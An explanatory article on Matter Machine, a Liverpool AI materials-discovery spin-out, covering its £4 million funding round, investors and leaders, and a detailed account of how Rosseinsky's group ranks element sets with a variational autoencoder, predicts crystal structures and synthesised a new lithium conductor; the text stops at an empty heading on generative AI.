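# Matter Machine's £4 million funding round and AI materials discovery at Liverpool

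## What is Matter Machine, and why is finding new materials hard?

Matter Machine uses AI, chemical expertise and automated experiments to look for new inorganic crystalline materials. It is a University of Liverpool spin-out, a company formed to commercialise university research. On 12 October 2026 it announced a £4 million pre-Series A round, a sale of shares before a company's first large round of venture capital. IP Group, a London-listed investor in science companies, led the round. The money will pay for more technical and commercial staff, further work on the discovery platform and engagement with industrial partners, according to *Spin-out secures £4M to accelerate AI-powered materials discovery* (Stamper, 2026). Matt Rosseinsky, a chemist at the university, founded the company, and Gordon Sanghera, the former chief executive of the DNA-sequencing firm Oxford Nanopore, has joined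 it to lead commercialisation.

An inorganic crystalline material, such as table salt, is a solid, usually not carbon-based, whose atoms sit in a repeating pattern. Greg Smith, chief executive of IP Group, named batteries, catalysts and advanced manufacturing as fields that could gain from finding such materials faster. In batteries, a standard example is lithium iron phosphate (LiFePO4), which researchers first reported as a cathode material in 1997. In catalysis, perovskite oxides, a family of compounds that often combine strontium or calcium with iron or manganese, speed up the release of oxygen when electricity splits water. Park and Walsh (2026), in *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction*, point to both as families that chemists have worked on heavily in recent decades. In electronics, barium titanate (BaTiO3) forms the insulating layers in many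 of the capacitors on a phone's circuit board.

### Composition and structure

A material's composition is which elements it contains and in what proportions. Its crystal structure is the repeating arrangement of its atoms. Properties such as hardness or conductivity depend on both. Materials with the same composition can have different structures. Quartz and cristobalite, for example, are both silicon dioxide, with one silicon atom for every two oxygen atoms, but their atoms connect in different patterns. Hundreds of different compositions can also share one structure.

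A material can therefore be new in its composition alone, or in its structure as well. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues in Rosseinsky's group illustrate the difference with lithium conductors in their 2025 review, *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*. Argyrodite is a mineral of silver, germanium and sulfur, Ag8GeS6. Chemists kept its structure and changed the elements to make new compositions, eventually arriving at five-element versions such as Li6.7Si0.7Sb0.3S5I. Working from a known structure is safer because the chemist starts with an arrangement of atoms that is known to form. Small changes in composition can also improve performance a great deal.

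Li7Si2S7I, which the Liverpool group reported in 2024, had both a new composition and a new structure. Its elements are nearly the same as those of the lithium argyrodites, but its atoms are arranged differently. A small change in ingredients can therefore change the structure abruptly, which is one reason chemists cannot simply extrapolate from what they know. The group then returned to the safer approach of modifying a known structure, replacing up to 55% of the silicon with germanium. This produced a new composition with a structure discovered only months earlier, and it conducts lithium better at low temperature.

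Antypov and colleagues argue that the field needs both substitution and the search for new structures, since somebody had to find every parent structure before anyone could improve on it. They also warn against letting substitution dominate. Their point about parent structures is hard to dispute, although a group that specialises in new structures would be expected to make this case.

The germanium material is also a solid solution, in which one element partly replaces another at random on the same sites, so the composition can vary continuously. Both 10% and 10.5% germanium are possible, for example, so there is no natural list of compositions to try.

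### The size of the search

Chemists have nearly 100 elements to choose from, and they usually narrow the search by picking a handful. A phase field is the set of all compositions that the chosen elements can form. For instance, lithium, tin, sulfur and chlorine define one phase field, and replacing the chlorine with iodine defines another.

Park, Onwuli and colleagues (2024) counted the simplest inorganic compositions in *Mapping inorganic crystal chemical space*. They took the first 103 elements, allowed for the different electric charges each can carry, and combined them in whole-number ratios with no number larger than eight. They then applied two rules of thumb: the charges must cancel out, and the element that attracts electrons most strongly must carry the most negative charge. Finally, they checked which compositions appear in the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials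 data.

| Elements in the compound | Compositions counted | Pass both rules | In the Materials Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 225,879 | 13,464 | 9,981 |
| Three | 77,637,589 | 10,779,441 | 36,866 |
| Four | 16,902,534,325 | 2,909,434,982 | 17,417 |

About six in a million of the four-element compositions that pass the rules are in the database. The rules are also a rough filter, as nearly two-thirds of the two-element compounds in the database break them, largely because metallic alloys do not follow the rules for balancing charges. The totals also depend on the counting method. *Computational Screening of All Stoichiometric Inorganic Materials* (Davies, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study by a team with some of the same members, counted more than a trillion four-element combinations before filtering and about ten billion after.

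Both counts leave out most solid solutions. *Element selection for crystalline inorganic solid discovery guided by unsupervised machine learning* (Vasylenko, Gamon and colleagues, 2021) reports a lithium conductor made at Liverpool, Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7. Its whole-number ratio is 33:10:33:7, so a count that stops at eight excludes it.

Structure multiplies the possibilities further, because a crystal's repeating unit has no upper size limit and one composition can adopt several structures. Antypov and colleagues caution against comparing the task with protein folding, where AI has had its best-known scientific success. A protein's sequence is known in advance, its local folds are well understood, and large databases of related proteins help predict its structure. Inorganic solids lack this hierarchy of sequence and local folds, and they draw on a much wider range of chemistry.

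The laboratory work is also difficult. *Probabilistic Isolation of Crystalline Inorganic Phases* (Ritchie, Gaultois and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine. A chemist picks a phase field, mixes starting materials in several proportions and heats them. The product is generally a mixture of crystals. X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays, may show a pattern that matches no known material, but there is usually too little of the unknown material to work out its structure or measure its properties. The chemist then has to adjust the proportions and try again until the unknown material dominates the sample. The temperature, atmosphere, container and starting materials can all change the outcome, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the material cannot exist.

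### Predicting stability

Computation can narrow the choice of materials before anyone tries to make one. The standard tool is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of an arrangement of atoms. DFT needs that arrangement as input, and for an unknown material nobody has it. Crystal structure prediction fills this gap by computing the lowest-energy arrangement for a given composition, typically by generating many arrangements and comparing their energies. It can handle only a limited number of atoms at a time, but a real crystal's repeating unit can be any size.

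The next step is to check whether the compound would hold together. The Materials Project's *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, a guide to the database's methods, uses barium titanate (BaTiO3) as its example. To find the formation energy per atom, researchers subtract the energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms in their elemental forms from the computed energy of BaTiO3, then divide by five, the number of atoms in the formula. A negative value means that the compound has less energy than the separate elements.

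That is necessary for stability at these conditions but not sufficient, because the compound must also beat every other compound that its atoms could form. Suppose that two elements, A and B, each have a formation energy of zero, and that they form a known compound AB at −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A researcher proposes a new compound, A3B, and computes its formation energy as −0.4 eV per atom. On its own this looks promising. But the same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of leftover A:

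A3B → AB + 2A

The two atoms in AB contribute −1.0 eV each and the leftover A contributes nothing, for a total of −2.0 eV, or −0.5 eV for each of the four atoms. A3B, at −0.4 eV per atom, is 0.1 eV per atom higher in energy than this mixture, so the calculation predicts that it will break up into AB and A.

On a graph of energy against composition, −0.5 is the height of the straight line from A to AB at the point where a quarter of the atoms are B. The lines joining the most stable compounds form the convex hull. The candidate's height above it, here 0.1 eV or 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, is its energy above the hull. A material with zero energy above the hull is predicted to be stable. A material can also lie above the hull because another structure with the same composition has lower energy.

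### Where the prediction goes wrong

It might still be possible to make A3B. Chemists call a material metastable if it has more energy than its competitors but persists because the change to a lower-energy form is blocked or slow. Diamond, for example, forms under high pressure, where it is the lowest-energy form of carbon, and does not noticeably turn into graphite at room temperature. *Single Crystals of Vanadium Oxides* describes the two general strategies for making a wanted form. One is to find conditions, such as pressure, under which that form is the most stable. The other is to control the reaction closely enough that the atoms get stuck in that form before they reach a more stable one.

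Metastable materials are common. Earlier calculations put about half of all experimentally known inorganic structures above the hull at absolute zero, and *Physical descriptor for the Gibbs energy of inorganic crystalline solids* reports about 34% when counting compositions instead. But nearly all known bulk inorganic solids lie within about 100 meV per atom of the hull, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), which puts the imaginary A3B right at the edge of that range. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) says that a successful synthesis above 200 meV per atom would be exceptional.

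The odds of making a predicted compound also depend on its chemistry. Sanz Rodrigo, Kryger-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enhanced discovery and accelerated synthesis of metal phosphosulfides*, computed energies for 909 hypothetical compounds of a metal with phosphorus and sulfur. Chemists have made 60% of the compositions that lie on the hull, but only 3% of those between 50 and 100 meV per atom above it. Among nitrides, by contrast, half of the metastable compounds that chemists have made lie more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. These percentages reflect what chemists have made so far, not how often they tried, so they probably understate what is possible.

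The opposite error, predicting that a compound is stable when it never forms in the furnace, matters more to a company that has to pay for the experiments. One cause is that the hull can be missing a competing compound. The Materials Project builds its diagrams from the computed energies of the known compounds in a chemical system, so they leave out any competitor that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose A3B had come out at −0.6 eV per atom, which is below the line from A to AB and would count as stable. If somebody later found a compound A2B at −0.9, the line would drop to −0.675 at A3B's composition, and A3B would be 0.075 eV per atom above the hull even though its own energy had not changed.

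Temperature is another cause, because the standard hull is calculated for absolute zero, while solid-state chemists often work at many hundreds of degrees. Heat favours disorder, so a candidate in which several similar metals each occupy their own sites may instead form a solid solution, with the metals scattered at random. Atoms may also move too slowly to reach the predicted arrangement, or a competing crystal may form first and use up the ingredients.

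*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Materials Project listed 21 structures of silicon dioxide within 10 meV per atom of the hull in August 2025, and that cristobalite, one of the most common forms, was not among them. The paper also tests the rule that anything within 50 meV per atom of the hull can be made. The rule selected about 80% of the compounds that chemists had made, but only 53% of the compounds it selected had been made. Some of the rest may yet prove makeable, so the share that can be made is likely to be higher. Even so, the hull seems better suited to ruling candidates out than to choosing among those that remain.

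### What counts as a discovery

Antypov and colleagues in Rosseinsky's group define materials discovery as making a material in the laboratory. They call computed structures "candidates for laboratory exploration, not discoveries themselves", however many there are and however good the method.

The definition suits a group with a strong laboratory, but the group's own results show why it is needed. When Vasylenko and colleagues explored the lithium–tin–sulfur–chlorine phase field, their calculations put the composition Li3SnS3Cl exactly on the hull. The material they eventually isolated was Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7, which has a related structure but different proportions. The calculations had narrowed the search, but only experiments could determine the actual composition. The group calls a structure computed for this purpose a probe structure. Its energy indicates whether a composition is worth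 trying, but nobody expects it to match the real material exactly.

Proposed inorganic crystals now outnumber those that chemists have made by more than ten to one, and Park and Walsh scored about 50 million hypothetical compositions in a single study. Laboratory tests are much scarcer. Prein and colleagues started from 4.4 million computed structures, used AI to pick those most likely to be makeable, and obtained usable samples for 16 targets. Seven samples matched the intended structure, and two more had the right composition but a different structure. Six of these nine products were the same as, or similar to, structures already on record, some of which the Materials Project had wrongly labelled as theoretical. Even after a material has been made, someone who knows the literature still has to establish that it is new.

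## Who invested the £4 million, and who runs the company?

IP Group told the London Stock Exchange on 12 October 2026 that it had led Matter Machine's £4 million funding round. The other investors it named were Northern Gritstone, the University of Liverpool Enterprise Fund, Norrsken Evolve, LYVA Labs and the Northern Universities Venture Fund. There may be more, since IP Group introduced the last three names with "including". Matter Machine can put the money towards the chemists, furnaces and X-ray equipment needed to make a material and check that it is new.

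A pre-Series A round funds the work a start-up must do before Series A, when investors often look for some evidence of demand for its product. IP Group also called the round "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more than the company accepted. The word is common in funding announcements, and outsiders learn little from it without a figure. Matter Machine has not said how much investors offered or how much it first asked for.

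IP Group described the uses of the money broadly, mentioning more staff, further work on the platform and commercial partners "across multiple sectors". It did not say how the £4 million would be split between them, and it named no partner, product or first target material.

### The investors

IP Group buys stakes in young science and technology companies, many of them university spin-outs, and hopes to sell them at a profit years later. In August 2026 its directors bought IP Group shares at about 67p each, according to the company's *Director/PDMR share purchases* (2026). At that price, the whole group is worth roughly £590 million.

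Matter Machine's lead investor, IP Group, is a listed company, so it does not have to wind up after ten years as many venture funds do. That should help Matter Machine, whose research may take a long time. But IP Group's shareholders can press for cash or sell up. In 2026 IP Group held talks about a possible offer for the whole group with Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers. IP Group's *Director/PDMR Shareholding* (2026), a notice about staff share awards, mentions the talks, which have since ended. By late July the New York investment firm Saba Capital had built an interest equal to 12.1% of the voting rights, according to IP Group's *Holding(s) in Company* (2026). Nearly all of that interest came through a swap, a contract that pays the holder any gains on shares it does not own. None of this has visibly changed how IP Group invests, but Matter Machine will need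 more money, and a new owner of IP Group might take a different view of early-stage science.

Parkwalk, which manages the Northern Universities Venture Fund, is an IP Group business. It runs funds under the Enterprise Investment Scheme, which gives UK taxpayers tax relief when they buy shares in small, young companies. The fund's money therefore comes from Parkwalk's clients, not IP Group's shareholders, and adds to what IP Group itself invested. But because Parkwalk belongs to IP Group, the fund's decision to invest is weaker evidence of Matter Machine's prospects than an unrelated investor's would be.

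Northern Gritstone is an investment company that backs technology businesses from universities in the north of England. Jim O'Neill, a former chief economist at Goldman Sachs, chairs it. *Liverpool AI materials spin-out Matter Machine raises £4m* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Northern Gritstone had invested in 51 companies between its launch in May 2022 and April 2026, and that it had £382 million in capital. The company has a multi-year partnership with the University of Liverpool, and Matter Machine is its first investment since that partnership began.

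The remaining investors are smaller. The Enterprise Fund belongs to the university, so the university has invested in a company built on its own research. LYVA Labs funds start-ups in the Liverpool City Region. Norrsken Evolve is an early-stage fund from Norrsken, a Swedish group that looks for companies with social or environmental aims.

Norrsken Evolve is thus the only one of the six investors without an evident tie to IP Group, the university or the region. These ties are not improper. Local investors know the scientists, and several of these funds exist to back northern spin-outs, which struggle to get attention elsewhere. Ingham cites a review by Tony Hickson of British spin-outs founded between 2013 and 2024. Just under half came from London, Oxford and Cambridge, but spin-outs there received two-thirds of the venture capital. Still, there was probably less independent confidence in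 the company than a list of six investors suggests.

The same regional gap is also relevant to the claim that this is the largest investment in a newly formed University of Liverpool spin-out. IP Group and the university make this claim in identical words, but neither gives the previous record. The claim also covers only new companies, so an older Liverpool spin-out may well have raised more. The sum is small for a company that uses AI to look for materials. CuspAI, a British rival, confirmed a $450 million round at a $2.6 billion valuation in July, according to *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026).

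### The undisclosed terms

Neither Matter Machine nor its investors have disclosed the valuation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the company the £4 million bought. If the investors valued it at £12 million before adding their money, they now own a quarter of it between them, but if they valued it at £6 million, they own 40%. The size of their stake matters because each later sale of shares shrinks the portion that the founder and staff hold, and a founder who has given up too much early on has less reason to stay.

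The amount each investor contributed to the £4 million is also private, and the stakes held by the university, Rosseinsky and Sanghera are unknown.

For a spin-out, the most important missing information may be the terms on which the university passed on its intellectual property. A university can transfer ownership of its patents and software to the company, or keep ownership and grant a licence. A licence can be exclusive or shared, can cover all uses or only some, and may require the company to pay the university a portion of its sales. The agreement also has to cover later inventions. Rosseinsky's academic group has published much of its method in journals, where competitors can read it, and is still doing research. First rights to what the group finds next would give the company a steady supply of new ideas. If the company has rights only to work that existed when it was formed, it would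 have to negotiate again or rely on its own staff.

Some of this should become public in time, because UK companies must report new shares and the price paid for them to Companies House, the official register, and list their directors and shareholders there. An outsider could work out the valuation from those filings. Hodgson (2026), in *University spin-out raises £4m to accelerate AI-powered materials discovery*, calls the company Matter Machine Technologies, or MMT, while everybody else calls it Matter Machine. However, web searches for either name lead to no company website or Companies House entry. All UK companies must register, so this one is presumably listed under another name, perhaps one the founders used before they chose a brand.

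### Sanghera's job

IP Group and the university both say Sanghera has joined to lead the "commercialisation strategy", but Ingham reports that he has joined as chief executive, "to run it". Someone in charge of commercial strategy decides what to sell and to whom, and negotiates with partners. A chief executive's job is broader, because it includes answering to the board for everything the company does, including how much of the £4 million it spends on experiments.

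Ingham's version has some support. The article quotes remarks by Sanghera about his fundraising plans that are not in the official release, so it draws on another source. Sanghera also says in the release that he is "excited to lead the company's development and growth", which fits a chief executive better than a head of sales. However, the university edited its announcement on 16 October, five days after Ingham's article appeared, and Stamper's text still has the narrower wording. A company that had appointed a well-known chief executive would also normally say so in its first press release.

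One possible explanation is that Sanghera has not fully left his previous employer. When Oxford Nanopore announced his successor in December 2025, it said he would stay on as an employee in an advisory role until early 2027. That could limit the time he can give Matter Machine or the title he can take, although nobody has said publicly that it does. He is probably running the company or soon will be, but his title is unconfirmed.

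### Oxford Nanopore as a track record

Sanghera built his reputation at Oxford Nanopore, an Oxford University spin-out whose devices read DNA by drawing it through tiny pores and measuring the change in an electrical current. He led the company from its start in 2005, and it floated on the London Stock Exchange in 2021 at a value of £3.4 billion. IP Group's announcement about Matter Machine gives that figure but doesn't cover how Oxford Nanopore has done since.

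Oxford Nanopore's shares peaked at £7.10 in December 2021, three months after the flotation, and had fallen by more than 70% by August 2025, according to UKTN's *Oxford Nanopore co-founder to step down as chief executive* (2025). That month, the company said that Sanghera would step down by the end of 2026. It was worth about £1.2 billion by the time it named Francis Van Parys, the head of the diagnostics firm Radiometer, to replace him, according to BusinessCloud's *New CEO of £1.2bn Oxford Nanopore revealed*. Van Parys took over on 2 March 2026, and Sanghera left the board the same day.

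Oxford Nanopore has grown, but it has never been cheap to run. BusinessCloud reported that the company's revenue rose by 22% to £223.9 million in 2025 and that it lost £145.2 million, about 65p for every pound of sales. In the first half of 2026 it lost £48.0 million on revenue of £116.7 million, about 41p per pound, according to its *Interim results for the 6 months ended 30 June 26* (2026). Its cash and liquid investments fell by £68 million in those six months, 17 times what Matter Machine has raised. The company hopes to break even in 2027 on a measure that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, and to stop consuming cash in 2028, 23 years after it was founded.

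Oxford Nanopore's share price has partly recovered since Sanghera left. It rose from £1.31 in August 2026, when a staff share plan bought stock (Oxford Nanopore, *Share Incentive Plan*, 2026), to £2.016 by 18 November (Oxford Nanopore, *Grant of LTIP awards; Director/PDMR Notification*). At that price, the 982 million shares in issue at the end of November (Oxford Nanopore, *Issue of Equity and Total Voting Rights*) are worth about £2.0 billion, some 40% less than the company was worth at its flotation.

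People who bought at the flotation and held on have therefore lost money. IP Group invested while Oxford Nanopore was still private, and its chief executive, Greg Smith, calls the company "one of the standout successes" in its portfolio. On 2 October 2026, ten days before the Matter Machine announcement, IP Group sold 10 million Oxford Nanopore shares for about £21 million. That is more than five times the Matter Machine round, but IP Group did not link the two and said only that the proceeds would support its portfolio and wider priorities. It kept 7.23% of Oxford Nanopore, then worth £151.5 million, and agreed not to sell those shares for 90 days, with some exceptions. The notice does not give the original cost of the shares it sold, so the sale alone doesn't show how good an investment they were, only that IP Group could still sell part of its stake 21 years after Oxford Nanopore was founded.

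The holding is also large for IP Group. At August prices, the shares it has kept would have been worth about £93 million, roughly 16% of IP Group's market value at the time. Its publicity lists other companies it has backed, including Hinge Health, Featurespace and First Light Fusion, but investors choose which companies to list, and a fair test of IP Group's judgement would also have to include its failures.

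IP Group has had a long time to assess Sanghera, who built Oxford Nanopore. Alan Aubrey, IP Group's former chief executive, has served on Oxford Nanopore's board, according to Scottish Financial Review's *DeepMatter hires former IP Group CEO Aubrey* (2022). IP Group's decision to back a company involving Sanghera is therefore informed, but it isn't disinterested, because IP Group still owns a sizeable stake in Oxford Nanopore and benefits from his good reputation.

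This history gives reasons for both confidence and doubt about Matter Machine. Sanghera has turned a laboratory technique into a business with more than £200 million a year in sales, which few founders of British spin-outs have done. He spent 16 years doing so before the flotation and will know how to keep investors interested in a product that is slow to arrive. But that company needed far more capital than Matter Machine has, and it is still losing money. It also had a device to sell, along with the flow cells and kits that customers use with it, whereas Matter Machine has not said what it will sell. If it sells research services or rights to new materials, much of Sanghera's experience with instruments will be of limited use, though his contacts among investors will still help.

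### Rosseinsky's role

The science comes from Matt Rosseinsky, a chemistry professor at the University of Liverpool and a Fellow of the Royal Society, whose group made the lithium conductors Li7Si2S7I and Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7. His university profile lists a role at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of British research, from 2015 to 2019, as well as the Davison Lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an award from the Chicago Section of the American Chemical Society, both in 2022. In 2024 he received an OBE for services to materials chemistry research and innovation.

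The honour closest to Matter Machine's business is the Eni Energy Frontiers Award, which he received in 2023 for the digital design and discovery of new energy materials. Eni is an Italian oil and gas company, so the prize suggests that at least one large industrial firm is interested in this kind of research, but it doesn't show that Eni or anyone else would pay Matter Machine for it.

IP Group describes Rosseinsky as the company's founder, and Ingham says he is its chief scientific adviser. Advisers usually work part-time, and the university still introduces him as a member of its chemistry department, so he has probably kept his academic post. This arrangement is common and gives the company access to his judgement without paying for a whole research group. The company has its headquarters in the university's Materials Innovation Factory, close to the academics whose work it wants to sell.

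It is unclear who will run Matter Machine's experiments from day to day, because the company has not named a head of research, a chair or any other employee. Rosseinsky's group has spent years learning when to trust a calculation and when to try another furnace temperature. The postdoctoral researchers and students who did the work have much of that knowledge, and Matter Machine has not said whether any of them have joined.

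## How does the Liverpool method decide what to make?

Matter Machine has not published an account of its platform. IP Group describes it as "combining deep experimental and materials characterization expertise with AI prediction", which could describe almost any company in the field, and the announcement mentions no algorithms, data sets or patents. Stamper's article for the university is no more specific. The best public evidence of how the platform works is the research of Rosseinsky's academic group, whose AI work Greg Smith of IP Group cited when he explained the investment. The company may be using the group's published methods, newer versions of them or something else, so the strengths and weaknesses of the published methods are only a guide to those of the platform.

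Antypov and colleagues, who belong to that group, divide the search into two questions: which elements to combine ("how to choose") and in what proportions ("where to look"). The 2021 study of lithium, tin, sulfur and chlorine by Vasylenko and colleagues is the clearest worked example of the method because it addresses the two questions in turn and ends with a measured material.

### Ranking sets of elements

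Vasylenko and colleagues started with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which has more than 200,000 entries, and selected 2,021 known compounds that each contain four elements, two of which form positive ions and two negative ions. They then grouped compounds with the same elements, regardless of proportions, because at this stage they only wanted to know whether a set of elements forms any four-element compound. For example, NaV2O4F and Na2VOF5 both count as evidence for the set sodium, vanadium, oxygen and fluorine.

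They described each element by 37 properties, such as its atomic weight and the size of its ions, so a set of four elements became a list of 148 numbers. The order of the elements has no meaning, so they entered every set in all 24 possible orders.

These lists went into a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses each list's 148 numbers to four, and the second half rebuilds an approximation of the original 148 from those four. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt lists match the originals as closely as possible. Because four numbers cannot hold 148 unrelated ones, the network can do this only by using patterns that recur across the training examples. The "variational" part is an extra constraint that makes neighbouring points in the four-number space rebuild into similar sets of elements, which makes the network less likely to memorise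 individual examples.

If p is the original list and p′ is the rebuilt one, the reconstruction error is the straight-line distance between them:

error = √[(p₁ − p′₁)² + (p₂ − p′₂)² + … + (p₁₄₈ − p′₁₄₈)²]

If a set of elements were described by only three properties, with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the network reproduced them as (0.3, 0.5, 0.7), the error would be √(0.01 + 0 + 0.04), or about 0.22. The error should be small for a set that resembles those known to form compounds, because the patterns the network learned also apply to it, and large for an unusual set.

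The team then chose which untried sets to score. They wanted a solid electrolyte, a solid that conducts ions and could replace the liquid in lithium batteries, so one element had to be lithium. For the second they allowed 15 elements, leaving out those that were toxic, scarce or likely to gain and lose electrons inside a battery. For the other two they allowed any pair from nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur, fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. These limits, which the chemists set before the network ranked anything, excluded most of the periodic table and left 315 combinations, of which 303 were unexplored.

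Lithium, tin, sulfur and chlorine came fifth in the network's ranking. To choose among the top five sets, the team looked up published measurements of how well lithium moves through known compounds that contain three of the four elements in each set. The team chose the fifth set because Li0.8Sn0.8S2, a compound of lithium, tin and sulfur, had the best figure. The group also used its ranking as a shortlist in the search that led to Li7Si2S7I. There it chose the ninth-ranked set over the first because sulfur and iodine ions differ more in size than sulfur and chlorine ions do.

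### How good is the ranking?

Vasylenko and colleagues tested the network by hiding a fifth of the known sets, training on the rest and checking how well it rebuilt the hidden ones. They did this five times, hiding a different fifth each time. On average, 79.8% of the hidden sets had a normalised error below 0.5, compared with 79.5% of the known sets overall. The network did about as well on sets it hadn't trained on as on those it had, so it had learned something general about which elements go together.

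But the test doesn't measure how often the network recommends a set of elements that forms nothing new. Suppose that 100 of the 303 untried sets can form a new compound, and that the network gives low errors to 80 of them. If it also gives low errors to 20 of the other 203 sets, four in five of its recommendations are right. If it gives low errors to 162 of them, only a third are right, about the same as choosing at random. The hidden-fifth test could give 80% in either case.

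The team could not measure this false-lead rate because they had no reliable failures to test against. Chemists rarely publish combinations of elements that failed, and a gap in the database may only mean that nobody has tried that combination. Training on successes alone was a sensible response, but it leaves the most commercially important number unknown, because a company spends furnace time and salaries on every false lead.

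The errors for the untried sets followed much the same distribution as those for the known ones, which gives some reason for concern. Perhaps most of the untried sets contain compounds, which is plausible given how carefully chemists had picked them. But a low error may simply be easy to get. The group works from the top of the ranking, where the errors are smallest and false leads may be less common.

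Later discoveries are better evidence. The set ranked eighth (lithium, phosphorus, sulfur and oxygen) turned out to contain a compound already in the literature but missing from the training data. Vasylenko and colleagues also cite three successes among other highly ranked sets, for a total of five including their own. However, the two papers reporting those three successes have first authors who also worked on the 2021 study. Chemists who spend their time on sets they find promising will make their discoveries there, whether or not the ranking is good. A fair test would have them explore some low-ranked sets too and compare the results.

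Ranking by resemblance also favours familiar chemistry. Antypov and colleagues accept that the predictions depend on the training data, to which they have since added more databases. A set of elements from an entirely new family would probably score badly even if it formed excellent materials. This matters less for a group that wants new structures, because familiar elements can still form unfamiliar ones.

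### Mapping the compositions

After choosing the elements, Vasylenko and colleagues looked for proportions that might give a stable compound. They selected 244 compositions across the phase field and computed a probe structure for each, as a stand-in for the real structure.

Finding even a stand-in is hard. *Computational materials design of crystalline solids* sets out that six numbers, three lengths and three angles, fix the shape of a crystal's repeating unit, and each atom inside it needs three more for its position. A unit with 20 atoms therefore takes 66 numbers. Chemists often picture the energy of all these arrangements as a landscape of hills and valleys. Standard software can easily move an arrangement to the bottom of the valley it starts in, but a landscape this large has a huge number of valleys, and the deepest may be far away.

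Most programs handle this with heuristic search. They sample many valleys, using rules of thumb to choose where to search next, and keep the best one they find. The Liverpool team used two such programs, which work differently enough that each is a check on the other.

ChemDASH, the group's own program, packed the sulfur and chlorine ions closely together and put the lithium and tin in the gaps. It then used a technique called basin hopping, repeatedly swapping atoms and letting each new arrangement settle. The technique keeps a swap that lowers the energy and occasionally keeps one that raises it, so that the search doesn't get stuck on an arrangement that is more stable than similar ones but not the most stable overall. The team allowed up to 600 swaps from the starting structures.

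XtalOpt, an evolutionary program, started from random structures and made new ones by combining parts of two existing structures, stretching the repeating unit or exchanging atoms. It ran for up to nine generations of 50 altered structures each. Both programs used DFT to compute the energies. Together they tried up to 1,200 structures at each composition, or at most about 293,000 across the whole phase field.

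Even that many attempts can miss the true structure. The repeating units were at most 13 ångströms (1.3 billionths of a metre) along each side, and a real crystal may need a larger one. The computed energy of a probe structure is therefore an upper bound, and if the search has missed a better arrangement, the composition is more stable than it looks. A probe structure close to the hull is an encouraging sign, assuming that the DFT energies are accurate and no competing compound is missing. One far above the hull may only mean that the search missed a better structure.

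An earlier discovery shows how much a probe structure can differ from the real material and still be useful. In a search among oxides of yttrium, strontium, calcium and gallium, the group's best probe structure led it to two new materials. The probe's composition lay between theirs, and neither material had its structure. But both contained some of the probe's small clusters of metal and oxygen atoms, according to Antypov and colleagues, so the calculation had apparently found the right kind of bonding even though it had the overall arrangement wrong.

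For lithium, tin, sulfur and chlorine, the 244 energies produced a map with a promising region within 50 meV per atom of the hull. Both programs independently put Li3SnS3Cl exactly on the hull. The group has since started choosing compositions in a way that requires fewer calculations. It first computes a spread of compositions chosen by their distance from known materials, then uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that picks each new calculation by how much it should reduce the uncertainty in the map.

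### From six samples to one material

Vasylenko and colleagues divided the phase field into a three-by-three grid, took the most stable composition from each square and dropped those with less than 10% lithium. This left six samples spread widely across the field. Making these, rather than only the composition with the lowest energy, protected the team against errors in the map.

The team heated the six samples in sealed quartz tubes and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. Four contained only known compounds. The other two, one of which was Li3SnS3Cl, also produced a set of X-ray peaks that matched nothing on record. They called the unknown material Phase A.

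They then used the impurities to work out its composition. When a sample mixes an unknown material with known ones, its overall composition must lie on a straight line between the unknown's composition and the average composition of the known materials. The strength of the X-ray peaks shows roughly how much of each material is present, and therefore how far along the line the unknown lies. The lines from the two samples crossed near Li3.6SnS3.6Cl0.4.

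The team made that composition as a seventh sample. It contained Phase A and only one impurity, Li4SnS4, so Phase A had to lie on the line that runs from Li4SnS4 through the seventh sample. Compositions on this line have the formula Li4−xSnS4−xClx, where x is 0 for Li4SnS4, 0.4 for the seventh sample and 1 for Li3SnS3Cl, the composition that the calculations had favoured. The chemists made several more samples along the line, and the impurity peaks vanished at x = 0.7, which gave Phase A the formula Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7. A more sensitive measurement with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, later found about 4% by weight of Li4SnS4 in the sample.

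The real structure was similar to the probe but less ordered. Every atom in the probe had its own site, whereas in the real material sulfur and chlorine share one set of sites at random, lithium and tin share another, and the extra lithium sits in gaps that were empty in the probe. A calculation on a small repeating unit with fixed sites could not have reproduced this disorder exactly.

Two hits in six samples is an impressive start, but it is unclear how much the calculations contributed. An experienced chemist might have found the same material by choosing six compositions without them, and the team did not run that comparison. Much of the progress after the first six samples came from careful diffraction work, which long predates AI. The synthesis was also manual. The chemists made the final material by grinding about 300 milligrams of powder with a pestle and mortar for 15 minutes and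 then heating it at 700°C for 12 hours. IP Group says that Matter Machine combines machine learning with automated experimentation, so the company's laboratory may be quite different.

Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7 was a disappointing battery material. Its conductivity within the crystal grains was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ siemens per centimetre (S/cm) at room temperature. Its total conductivity, which includes the resistance where grains meet, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ S/cm. The two known forms of its parent material, Li4SnS4, have total conductivities of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ S/cm, roughly 30 to 45 times higher. Antypov and colleagues give 10⁻² S/cm as a key threshold for solid-state batteries, more than 4,000 times the new material's total conductivity.

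The new material did have one practical advantage. It survived 400 hours of lithium passing back and forth between two lithium electrodes, while some related tin sulfides are attacked by lithium metal. Lithium ions also move through it along a path that nobody had observed before in this type of sulfide. But the VAE and the probe structures only estimate whether a new material is likely to form. They don't predict its conductivity, and the only guide to usefulness in this study was the conductivity of related compounds.

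### Adding generative AI

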